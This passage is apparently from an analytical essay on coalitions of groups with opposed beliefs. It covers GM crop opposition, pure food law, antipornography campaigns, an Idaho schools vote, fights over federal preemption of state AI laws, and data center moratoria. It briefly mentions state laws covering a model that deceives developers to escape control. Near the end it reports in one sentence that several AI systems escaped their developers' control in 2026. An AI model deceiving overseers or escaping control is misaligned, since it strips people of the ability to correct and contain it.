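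MASIPAG had no reason to make an exception for Golden Rice. It wants farmers to keep and multiply traditional varieties, and it attributes malnutrition to poverty and low wages, which it believes "techno-fixes" can't cure. But members who mainly feared unsafe food or corporate monopolies had good reason to treat these crops differently, and the campaign gave them no way to do so. Over time the campaign became somewhat locked into its position, like the groups that kept opposing existing reactors.

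### What opponents count as success

Defenders of the campaign judge it by people's rights and control over their food rather than by harvests or cases of blindness. SEARICE (2024), a Southeast Asian group that works with small farmers, called the ruling a huge victory for Filipino farmers and for food sovereignty, the idea that people should control their own food system. In GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*, MASIPAG calls the ruling a triumph for people asserting their constitutional rights. Greenpeace says Filipinos should be free to choose the technology that suits them.

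By these measures the campaign succeeded, and someone who cares most about who gets to decide may find the lost harvests acceptable. The argument from choice is weaker for Golden Rice, however, because the court stopped every Filipino farmer from growing it, including those who wanted to. In Europe, labels let shoppers choose, but the national bans stopped farmers from growing the crops, though many had been as eager to grow them as American farmers were.

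### The European rules of 2026

Newer methods can edit a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way still fell under the GMO laws. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a regulation that relaxes those laws. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the regulation creates two categories. Plants with only a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced count as conventional once officials verify this. Plants with larger changes still need a risk assessment and authorization. Companies can patent both kinds, with safeguards meant to keep seed affordable for farmers.

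A coalition of 30 farm and food organizations welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents said in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so no plants can benefit before mid-2028.

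Parliament insisted on one exception. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter the lighter category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The anti-GM coalition could have asked for roughly this kind of trait-based rule in 1999. The rule fits the evidence fairly well for herbicide tolerance but not for insect resistance, since insect-resistant crops cut pesticide use most.

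## Alliances between groups with opposed beliefs in pure food and pornography law

Opponents of GM crops had different motives, but most could appear at the same rally without embarrassment, which some allies can't do. In the 1980s, American feminists and religious conservatives both campaigned against pornography but opposed each other on almost everything else. The conservatives got much of what they wanted and the feminists got very little. The earlier campaign for pure food also united groups with quite different beliefs, but it won a federal law that gave something to each of them.

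### The campaign for pure food

In the late nineteenth century, American manufacturers cheapened food in ways that buyers could not easily detect. According to *Pure Food and Drug Movement*, an encyclopedia article, they added dyes and preservatives and bulked out their products with lard, cheap oils, sand, and sawdust. Congressman Hendrick Wright introduced a broad food-purity bill in 1879. It failed, as did the bills that followed over the next quarter century.

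Van Dyke and Amos summarize why three groups campaigned together for pure food laws. The Farmers' Alliance, which was strong in the West, blamed big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League argued that women had to enter politics over food because it was their job to protect the household.

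*Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906* (Haydu, 2012) concludes that these different accounts of the problem broadened the coalition and helped pass the law. Women's groups acted as what Haydu calls "frame brokers" by presenting impure food as a threat to mothers and children, which brought in new supporters and tactics. For example, the magazine *Good Housekeeping* campaigned for state and national laws and also certified pure foods itself, according to *Who Shall Meet the Foe If Not She?* (2002).

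Groups in a closer partnership may have to change what they say. The temperance union and the suffragists did not work together at first because they disagreed about the proper role of women. They allied only after the suffragists began to argue that women's special knowledge would be valuable in politics. The pure food groups do not seem to have had to change what they said.

The breadth of the coalition can't explain why the law took so long. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, find that the competing interests of producers, officials and consumers prevented an effective coalition for many years. Kentucky bourbon distillers wanted rules that would hurt makers of blended whiskey, sugar producers fought glucose producers, and makers of cream of tartar fought makers of alum over baking powder. These findings are compatible with Haydu's, because the farmers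 and temperance women disagreed only about why food should be pure, which did not affect the wording of a bill, while the distillers disagreed about the wording because it would decide who lost business.

### What the 1906 act required

The U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) banned adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from trade between states. Food was adulterated if it contained an added poison, had been replaced with something else, or was colored to hide its poor quality. It was misbranded if the label was false or misleading. Makers could still sell imitations and blends if they plainly labeled them as such. Government chemists would examine samples, and prosecutors could seize goods and seek fines of up to $200 for a first offense. Makers did not have to prove that a product was safe before selling it.

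The act gave each group some of what it wanted. Labels on medicines had to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine or other listed drugs they contained, and candy could not contain liquor, which presumably pleased the temperance union. Farmers got a rule against passing off imitations, and consumers got government testing. But the act did not restrict the sale of alcohol, reduce the power of eastern companies, or require makers of proprietary foods to reveal their recipes. According to American Heritage, sellers of quack medicines at first treated the act as a joke.

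The law's value also did not depend on any one group's theory. Honest labels are useful even if the temperance women were wrong that impure food causes drunkenness.

### Minneapolis and Indianapolis

Religious conservatives objected to pornography because it showed sex outside marriage and, they believed, encouraged lust and weakened families. They wanted wider and stricter obscenity laws. Antipornography feminists believed that pornography taught men to see women as inferior and encouraged rape. They opposed obscenity law, which took no account of harm to women.

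The feminists' main proposal began as a neighborhood dispute. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minneapolis Anti-pornography Ordinance*, residents of South Minneapolis began protesting in 1977 against pornographic bookstores and theaters on Lake Street. They objected most to customers who harassed women on the surrounding streets. The residents gained an ally in the police, who sympathized with them but concentrated on a different group, men who went to the bookstores to have sex with other men. The police arrested more than 3,500 of these men between 1979 and 1985.

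In 1983 the residents turned to Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar, and Andrea Dworkin, a writer, who were teaching a class on pornography at the University of Minnesota. The city council hired them to amend its civil rights ordinance. Their amendment defined pornography as discrimination against women and let people harmed by it sue the producers and sellers. The council passed it seven to six on December 30. Mayor Donald Fraser, known for strong feminist convictions, vetoed it because he thought the definition was too vague to survive in court. He vetoed a revised version in July 1984.

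By then, Indianapolis had adopted a similar ordinance with very different supporters. *Rethinking Coalitions* (Whittier, 2014) describes how the feminist and conservative movements stayed apart. In Minneapolis, feminist organizations campaigned for the ordinance, and its supporters on the council were Democrats and liberal Republicans. In Indianapolis, its sponsor was Beulah Coughenour, a Republican councilwoman who opposed feminism. Members of the Moral Majority, a religious conservative organization, turned out for a crucial vote, and the city's feminist groups took no part. MacKinnon helped with the wording and the witnesses, but so quietly that some council members assumed she was a conservative.

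Conservatives supported the ordinance partly because it relied on civil lawsuits, which they hoped would avoid the constitutional limits on obscenity law. The two sides could therefore back the same text, much as the pure food groups had done, without agreeing about sex, women or the family.

### The defeat in court

Mayor William Hudnut signed the Indianapolis ordinance on May 1, 1984. Booksellers and publishers sued within hours, according to *U.S. Judge Strikes Down Feminist Pornography Law in Indianapolis*, a plaintiffs' account from Media Coalition. The account also says that at least half a dozen other cities were likely to follow Indianapolis. A federal judge struck the ordinance down that November.

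The Seventh Circuit agreed in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985). The ordinance defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words", if the material also did one of six things, such as presenting women as enjoying rape or pain. It restricted selling such material, coercing people into performing in it and forcing it on anyone. People injured in an attack caused by specific pornography could also sue its maker or seller.

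Obscenity law covers only works that, taken as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The ordinance made no exception for works with such value, and the judges were unsure how the city would treat the *Iliad*. Their main objection was that the law allowed explicit material showing women as equals but penalized explicit material showing them as submissive. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote, "This is thought control." The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, but ruled that the government could not favor one view of women over another. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986.

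The alliance did not cause this defeat. The version that feminists and liberals had passed in Minneapolis used much the same definition, and Fraser had predicted that it would fail. A coalition's agreement on a precise text does not ensure that the courts will allow it.

Feminists who opposed the ordinance also had unlikely allies. They filed briefs on the same side as the booksellers and publishers, some of whom sold material that these feminists considered sexist. But they and their allies mostly wanted the same thing from the court, and other feminists criticized them much less for these alliances.

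### The Meese Commission

The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, known as the Meese Commission after Edwin Meese, met for about a year in 1985 and 1986. Conservatives dominated it. Its members included James Dobson, the founder of Focus on the Family, and its executive director, Alan Sears, later ran an antipornography organization. One commissioner was sympathetic to the feminists, but they had no representative of their own on the commission.

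Whittier counted the activists who testified before the commission and before Congress, and how many of them represented an organization:

| Witnesses | Antipornography feminists | Antipornography conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Meese Commission | 11 | 16 |
| Representing an organization | 5 | 16 |
| Congress, 1981–1991 | 13 | 13 |
| Representing an organization | 4 | 12 |

Antipornography feminists and conservatives spoke about equally often in Congress, but the conservatives had more influence. An organization suggests to officials that voters support it, and its staff can build relationships with those officials over years. The feminists appeared at only four hearings in the decade, and most of them spoke at a single hearing in 1984.

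Feminist language reached the government. The commission's report prominently quoted Dworkin on what pornography did to women, and between about 1984 and 1988 some conservatives began to talk about harm to women as well as sin. In 1987 Sears told a House hearing that pornography led to sexual harassment and racial hatred, as feminists said, but also to divorce, promiscuity and "compulsive masturbation". He wanted stricter enforcement of obscenity law. When he testified about the "health of women" the next year, he meant that married men who had sex with other men at adult bookstores might infect their wives.

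Policy followed the conservative program. The Justice Department stepped up obscenity prosecutions, and bills in Congress extended obscenity law to child pornography and to new media such as telephone services and cable television. In eight Supreme Court cases on pornography between 1981 and 1991, religious conservative organizations filed eleven briefs supporting tougher measures. Feminist antipornography groups filed none, because those cases concerned obscenity and zoning laws that they opposed.

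It's unclear how much the feminists contributed to these results. Ronald Reagan was president and religious conservatives already had strong allies in Washington, so they would probably have got more prosecutions anyway. Whittier's evidence shows that conservatives used feminist arguments, but not that those arguments changed anyone's vote. It's much clearer that the feminists failed to get their own remedy.

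### Cooperation at a distance and its cost

Whittier thinks the feminists and conservatives who campaigned against pornography were not a coalition, though many writers treat them as the classic coalition of political opposites. She calls them "collaborative adversarial movements", meaning opponents who share one goal and cooperate on it in limited ways. They held no protests together, had few social ties and relied mostly on different politicians. The papers of one leading feminist group, Women Against Violence in Pornography and Media, contain no correspondence with conservative antipornography organizations.

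Feminists and conservatives kept their distance partly to protect their reputations, but this didn't work well for the feminists. According to Public Seminar's *When did coalitional organizing between feminists and conservative women become impossible?* (2018), other feminists called MacKinnon and her allies censors, "anti-sex" and, worst of all in the Reagan years, conservatives. MacKinnon repeatedly had to defend the work in Indianapolis. Whittier attributes the charge mainly to the feminists' dealings with a conservative government rather than with conservative organizations, so avoiding joint marches could not have prevented it.

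The criticism also made the feminists less effective. Major women's organizations avoided the issue because their members were fighting over it, which is one reason so many feminist witnesses spoke only for themselves. Conservatives risked less. Coughenour worried about working with radical feminists and told a journalist, "It's very dangerous", but the conservative movement hardly objected to the campaign against pornography. By the late 1980s antipornography feminism was shrinking and had lost touch with both the conservatives and much of the women's movement.

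Feminists and conservatives later agreed on the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. According to Smith College's *Prof Whittier Uniting Foes Through Shared Goals*, this happened only after both sides saw domestic violence as a criminal justice issue. They then wanted similar remedies for it, which they never did for pornography after the ordinance failed.

### The Idaho schools campaign

In 2011 Idaho's Republican leaders passed three education laws. The first limited what teachers' unions could negotiate and phased out tenure, the second paid bonuses based partly on test scores, and the third required laptops and online credits for high school students. Opponents forced a vote on them in November 2012, as Propositions 1, 2 and 3.

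The main allies were the Idaho Education Association, the state's teachers' union, and a new group called Idaho Parents and Teachers Together. They formed a limited coalition and deliberately kept their organizations separate. Education Week (2012) reported that teachers' unions led the petition drive, while the new group's founders, Mike Lanza and Maria Greeley, managed the campaign for a "no" vote. Lanza, a Boise father, had not been active in politics before.

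According to *Foul Weather Friends*, a study of the campaign, the separation partly protected the allies from their opponents' arguments, made the partnership easier to enter and helped them appeal to a broad public. Presumably opponents found it harder to dismiss a parent than a union official as someone protecting teachers' jobs.

Majorities of 57, 58 and 67 percent rejected the laws, even though Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, won 65 percent of the vote in Idaho the same day, The Spokesman-Review reported. The separation may not explain much of this result. Education Next's *Ballot Propositions in Idaho* suggests that voters who were skeptical of unions were still willing to listen to their own children's teachers, who were often neighbors.

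### What made partnership safer

A precise shared text helped the allies in all three campaigns while it lasted. Idaho's text was the safest because voters could only accept or reject existing laws, so neither ally could change the demand. The pure food groups had to accept compromises, but they could read the bill and judge what they were getting. After the courts struck down the Indianapolis ordinance, feminists and conservatives agreed only that there should be less pornography, and the more powerful side decided what that meant.

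Working through separate organizations let the pure food groups keep their own explanations and probably made the Idaho parents more credible. It was not enough to protect the antipornography feminists, whose critics judged them by who else supported the law. Separation probably works better when a group's members do not strongly object to its ally.

Comparable strength seems to matter more. Van Dyke and Amos warn that a poor organization takes a risk when it allies with a much richer one, which may try to take control. The feminists ran a similar risk. Their partner never controlled their organizations, but it had better access to policymakers. The Idaho union was larger and better established than the parents' group, but it needed the parents' standing with voters, so the bargain was more equal.

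An end date limits how long allies have to put up with each other. The Idaho campaign was set to end on election day, though *Prop 1 2 3 Opponents Worry Idaho Legislature Will Revive Repealed Education* (Boise State Public Radio, 2012) reported that its leaders soon worried legislators would revive the laws. The pure food groups could stop once Congress acted, but nobody knew when that would be. The antipornography campaign had no agreed end. Antipornography feminists stayed out of the later obscenity cases, but by then other feminists already saw them as allies of the right.

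## The 2025 defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws

In June 2025, songwriters, unions, Republican governors, bereaved parents, AI risk groups and listeners to Steve Bannon's podcast all wanted the Senate to remove a budget bill provision that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, and opponents defeated a second attempt at a ban that winter. In 2026, however, Anthropic and some members of Congress drafted bills that would leave child-safety laws in place but override the state laws that AI risk advocates cared about most.

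### What the provision would have done

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws with federal law. It normally replaces them with a national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990. The AI provision would have overridden state laws without replacing them, which Congress had never really tried before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Adam Thierer of R Street Institute had proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China, and that Congress needed time to write a single set of national rules.

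The House version barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the whole budget bill by one vote on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the AI provision.

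Estimates of how many laws were at risk differ, presumably because people counted different kinds of law. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, while Public Citizen found more than 200 laws that the provision would probably override. The laws dealt with sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms, automated phone scams and similar problems, and hardly any concerned catastrophe. California's legislature passed a bill on extreme risks, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed another, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ban.

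Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes. Senate rules require everything in it to affect the budget, so under Senator Ted Cruz's version, states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Obsolete's analysis found that a state taking any of the new money could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband program. Montana's share of that program equaled 22 percent of the state budget, and New York's equaled 0.3 percent, so the offer would have tempted poor, rural and mostly Republican states the most. The change satisfied Senate rules, but Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that it backfired politically, because opponents could warn states that they might lose their broadband money.

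### Who opposed it

The opponents were mostly defending different laws:

- **State officials** wanted to keep their own powers. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among them. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted light regulation, but that the ban would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed.
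- **Parents and child-safety groups** wanted to hold chatbot companies responsible. Megan Garcia, who is suing one such company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers against the ban.
- **Musicians and other creators** wanted protection from AI copies of their voices and work. Songwriters of North America (2025) told senators that, for many members, state laws were the only quick remedy. Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) came from an alliance of more than 180 organizations.
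- **Unions**, including the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, feared that employers would be free to misuse AI.
- **Populist conservatives** distrusted the big technology companies, which they blamed for suppressing conservative opinions online during the pandemic. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) lists the Heritage Foundation among the opponents too.
- **AI risk groups** wanted states to be able to act while Congress did nothing. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the ban, as did Encode, a youth advocacy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article.

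These groups sent joint letters and did some lobbying together, but they had no common program. They were a limited coalition at most, and some members seem to have worked in parallel.

The ban's opponents said very little about extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about it a great deal, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that almost nobody had mentioned catastrophic risk. Greene did say she would not vote for "skynet", the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but her main complaint was about states' rights.

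### The compromise and the vote

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47, counting independents who vote with them. An amendment to remove the ban would fail on a tie, so opponents needed four Republicans. By late June they had Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law, the ELVIS Act, against copying singers' voices with AI.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz for a five-year ban that would not cover laws on child safety or on people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn hoped the deal would help her own children's safety bill advance, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

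That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis of the new text, in which Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the exemptions probably did not work, because a state law would also have to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law requiring chatbots to protect children burdens chatbots by design, so a company could argue in court that the exemption did not cover it. More than 130 organizations made the same objection in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The AFL-CIO thought the deal was worse than the original in one respect, because the burden test could also block common-law claims against AI companies.

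Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes Monday's events almost hour by hour. That morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, asked Bannon for the first hour of his show to attack the deal. The two told listeners to call their senators, and Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon phoned Blackburn to offer support if she withdrew, and Davis urged the White House to keep Trump from endorsing the deal. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the Cruz provision was "not acceptable", and an hour later she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove it. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then gave the amendment a fourth Republican vote. Trump said nothing publicly, and after 4 a.m. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision.

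The final count greatly overstates the opposition to the ban. Neil Chilson, who supported the ban, said that Blackburn's withdrawal had caused chaos, and that Republican leaders then arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the budget bill. Thom Tillis voted the other way, so the vote was not unanimous. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic mostly supports him, because the outcome depended on about four senators, one of whom had been on the other side that morning.

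### Who moved the votes

Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute agreed that events had gone basically as the two men described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

LawAI and the groups that circulated its analysis probably deserve more credit than that account gives them. Blackburn had accepted the deal because she thought it protected children and performers, and she said afterward that there were "problems with the language". The analysis gave her a reason to withdraw, and the callers made withdrawing politically safe. An AI risk group acting alone would have lacked the callers, and there is no sign that they would have found the flaw themselves.

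Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the opposition worked because it looked genuine. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which argues against AI safety groups organizing a popular movement, he writes that policymakers believed ordinary voters opposed the ban and that its supporters had no good answer. He thinks that if safety groups had spent the previous months organizing populist conservatives, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls as the work of wealthy donors. In his view, they could not do so only because the activist group PauseAI played such a small part compared with Bannon.

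Leicht is probably right about what senators believed, but the campaign was hardly spontaneous. Bannon's listeners called because he told them to. Issue One, a political reform group, says it mobilized more than 60,000 people and helped unite over 30 organizations, and Demand Progress had organized a letter from more than 140. It probably helped that many of the callers were Republican voters with no visible connection to AI safety money. The next fight is also weak evidence against Leicht, because the coalition won even though it was well known in Washington by the end of 2025.

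### What the vote was worth to AI risk advocates

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the ban's defeat a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban as long as it exempted laws protecting children and performers. Hashim thought a ban aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

Still, the ban's defeat protected something the risk advocates wanted, even though most of the people who defeated it had other aims. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The California and New York bills required large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing severe risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Both were weaker than SB 1047, which had relied more on liability. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the two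 states' laws also cover a model that deceives its developers to escape their control, which is close to the risk advocates' central fear. The original ban would have blocked all of these laws until 2035.

The fight may also have made national Democrats less willing to oppose state AI laws. Some, such as Nancy Pelosi, had opposed SB 1047. A consultant advising the ban's opponents told Obsolete that the industry's attempt to stop all state laws through a Republican bill made it harder for Democrats to side with the industry against any particular one. This is plausible, although the consultant was not neutral.

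### The attempts that followed

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up in December. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among the opponents. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* also names Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders and AI safety advocates, and says the coalition "held strong".

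UnHerd (2025) noted that Trump had already threatened to sue states over their AI laws and cut their funding. In December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and putting some states' broadband money at risk. A president can't repeal state laws, so they stayed in place but became riskier to enforce. The order also called for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws except those on child safety, which would have given the coalition's child-safety advocates much of what they wanted.

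Some creators were also being offered protections of their own. In March 2026 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it "strongly supports" the administration's new AI policy framework, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union praised the framework's recognition that performers need protection. OpenAI and several creators' groups support the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital copies of people. The creators had never promised to defend laws on catastrophic risk, so these positions were not a betrayal.

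The proposals changed a great deal between 2025 and the end of 2026:

| Proposal | Date | State AI laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| House budget provision | May 2025 | Most, for ten years |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise | June 2025 | Most, for five years, in states that took the new money |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | Laws on frontier developers, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (first version) | July 2026 | Laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models |
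| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | Laws on frontier models, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | By December 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules |

The two bills of summer 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Unlike the ban, the bills offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. But the laws they would override were roughly the ones Hashim had expected Congress to give up. DLA Piper's *US Federal* says that the June draft would leave state laws on companion chatbots in place but possibly override all three frontier laws.

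Risk groups disagreed about how to respond, because the federal rules were better than anything Congress had considered before. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the draft but praised its attention to loss of control. In a news report that ArcaMax republished, he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and mentioned child safety, consumer protection and advanced AI. The bill gained some advocates' support after its sponsors revised it as the FRONTIER Act. The Alliance for a Better Future called that version a "serious step forward" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried.

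### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had sided with the coalition in 2025. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes three parts of the draft. Outside evaluators would not need a license. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's judgment. States would lose their frontier laws and their power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, though they would keep their child-safety laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

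Amodei had objected in 2025 that the ban left no federal policy in place of state laws, so a bill that supplied one was consistent with his position. Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on AI that does AI research. But the draft would have made weak rules permanent, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer go further. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. As in Bruce Yandle's account of regulation, the commercial partner also wanted regulation, but on its own terms.

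### From blocking to building

After the 2025 vote, Amba Kak of AI Now Institute described the coalition's difficulty by saying, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want". Groups can help block a bill for any reason, and each new reason brings in more people, but to pass one they have to agree on what it requires. Mowshowitz made a similar point, that advocates who want a good bill should argue for it on the grounds that matter to them. One of his readers drew the opposite lesson, that the way to pass a bill is to fill it with things other people want.

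Blocking a bill in Congress is also much easier than passing one. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That month, Republican Senator Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

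In May 2026, Curi reported, a group of more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. This is the closest that risk advocates and populist conservatives have come to agreeing on a specific new policy. Testing would directly serve the risk advocates' aim. It might also suit people who care mainly about children or jobs, but it would not by itself give them much.

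By December, three bills in Congress proposed creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

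None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The coalition's two victories probably contributed by showing that preemption without strong federal rules would fail. News in the summer of 2026 that several AI systems had escaped their developers' control probably contributed too. If Hashim was right in 2025 that Congress would have given up the frontier laws alone, it was much less willing to do so by the end of 2026.

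The bills' immediate problem was a lack of support. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

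## Opposition to data centers in 2025 and 2026

While Congress argued over AI bills, town boards and state governments began to block data centers. In July 2026 New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits or construction. Its supporters mostly wanted to keep electricity bills down and protect water and farmland, and it has probably done little to slow the most advanced AI. But some of the groups that campaigned for it now also want to ban superintelligence.

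### How the opposition spread

Perth, a town in upstate New York, passed a one-year moratorium in June 2025, citing energy use and local control. The Rockefeller Institute, a policy research group in Albany, has tracked similar measures in Connecticut, Missouri and Maine. In May 2026 more than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, where a developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres. The board unanimously approved a six-month halt.

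The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide halt to new data centers in October 2025, and says it was the first national organization to do so. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he drew up with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centers until the country had strong safeguards for workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment, according to Food & Water Watch's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to “Keep People First”* (2026).

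Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reported that at least twelve states were considering pauses of their own that spring. Maine came closest to enacting one. Both chambers of its legislature passed LD 307, but the governor vetoed it on April 24. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* attributes such bills partly to growing public mistrust of AI and the large technology companies.

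The issue helped Democrats in the November midterms, but it doesn't split neatly along party lines. Peculiar, Missouri, and Groton, Connecticut, have restricted data centers. According to *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, Republican-governed Texas adopted a moratorium after New York did. In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, accused Governor Kathy Hochul of failing to prepare for the industry.

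It's hard to say how many projects opponents have stopped. The website Live in the Future cites a Bernstein Research estimate that local and state opposition has frozen 38 gigawatts of planned capacity, worth about $380 billion. That is two and a half times the 15 gigawatts the site says now operate in the United States. The estimate probably overstates what opponents achieved, because developers drop some planned projects even without opposition. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov 2026) reports that power shortages and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoria are.

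### Law or executive order in New York

New York's data center moratorium is in force through Executive Order 62, which Governor Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, as the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains. Some accounts credit the legislature, which passed a moratorium on June 4 as part of a broader bill on data centers, but Hochul signed the order instead of acting on that bill. The headline of the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* describes the bill as the first in the nation "if signed". On December 2 the bill was still on its way to the governor, and its supporters rallied to urge her to sign it, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

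The bill and the order differ in several ways. This account of the bill's terms comes from a summary by one of its sponsors, Anna Kelles, in a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026).

| | Bill passed June 4 | Order signed July 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study |
| Grid costs | Data centers must pay for the new infrastructure they need | State officials consider how to make data centers pay |
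| Wages | Builders must pay prevailing wages | Prevailing wages are part of a framework for community benefits |
| Status on December 2 | Unsigned | In force |

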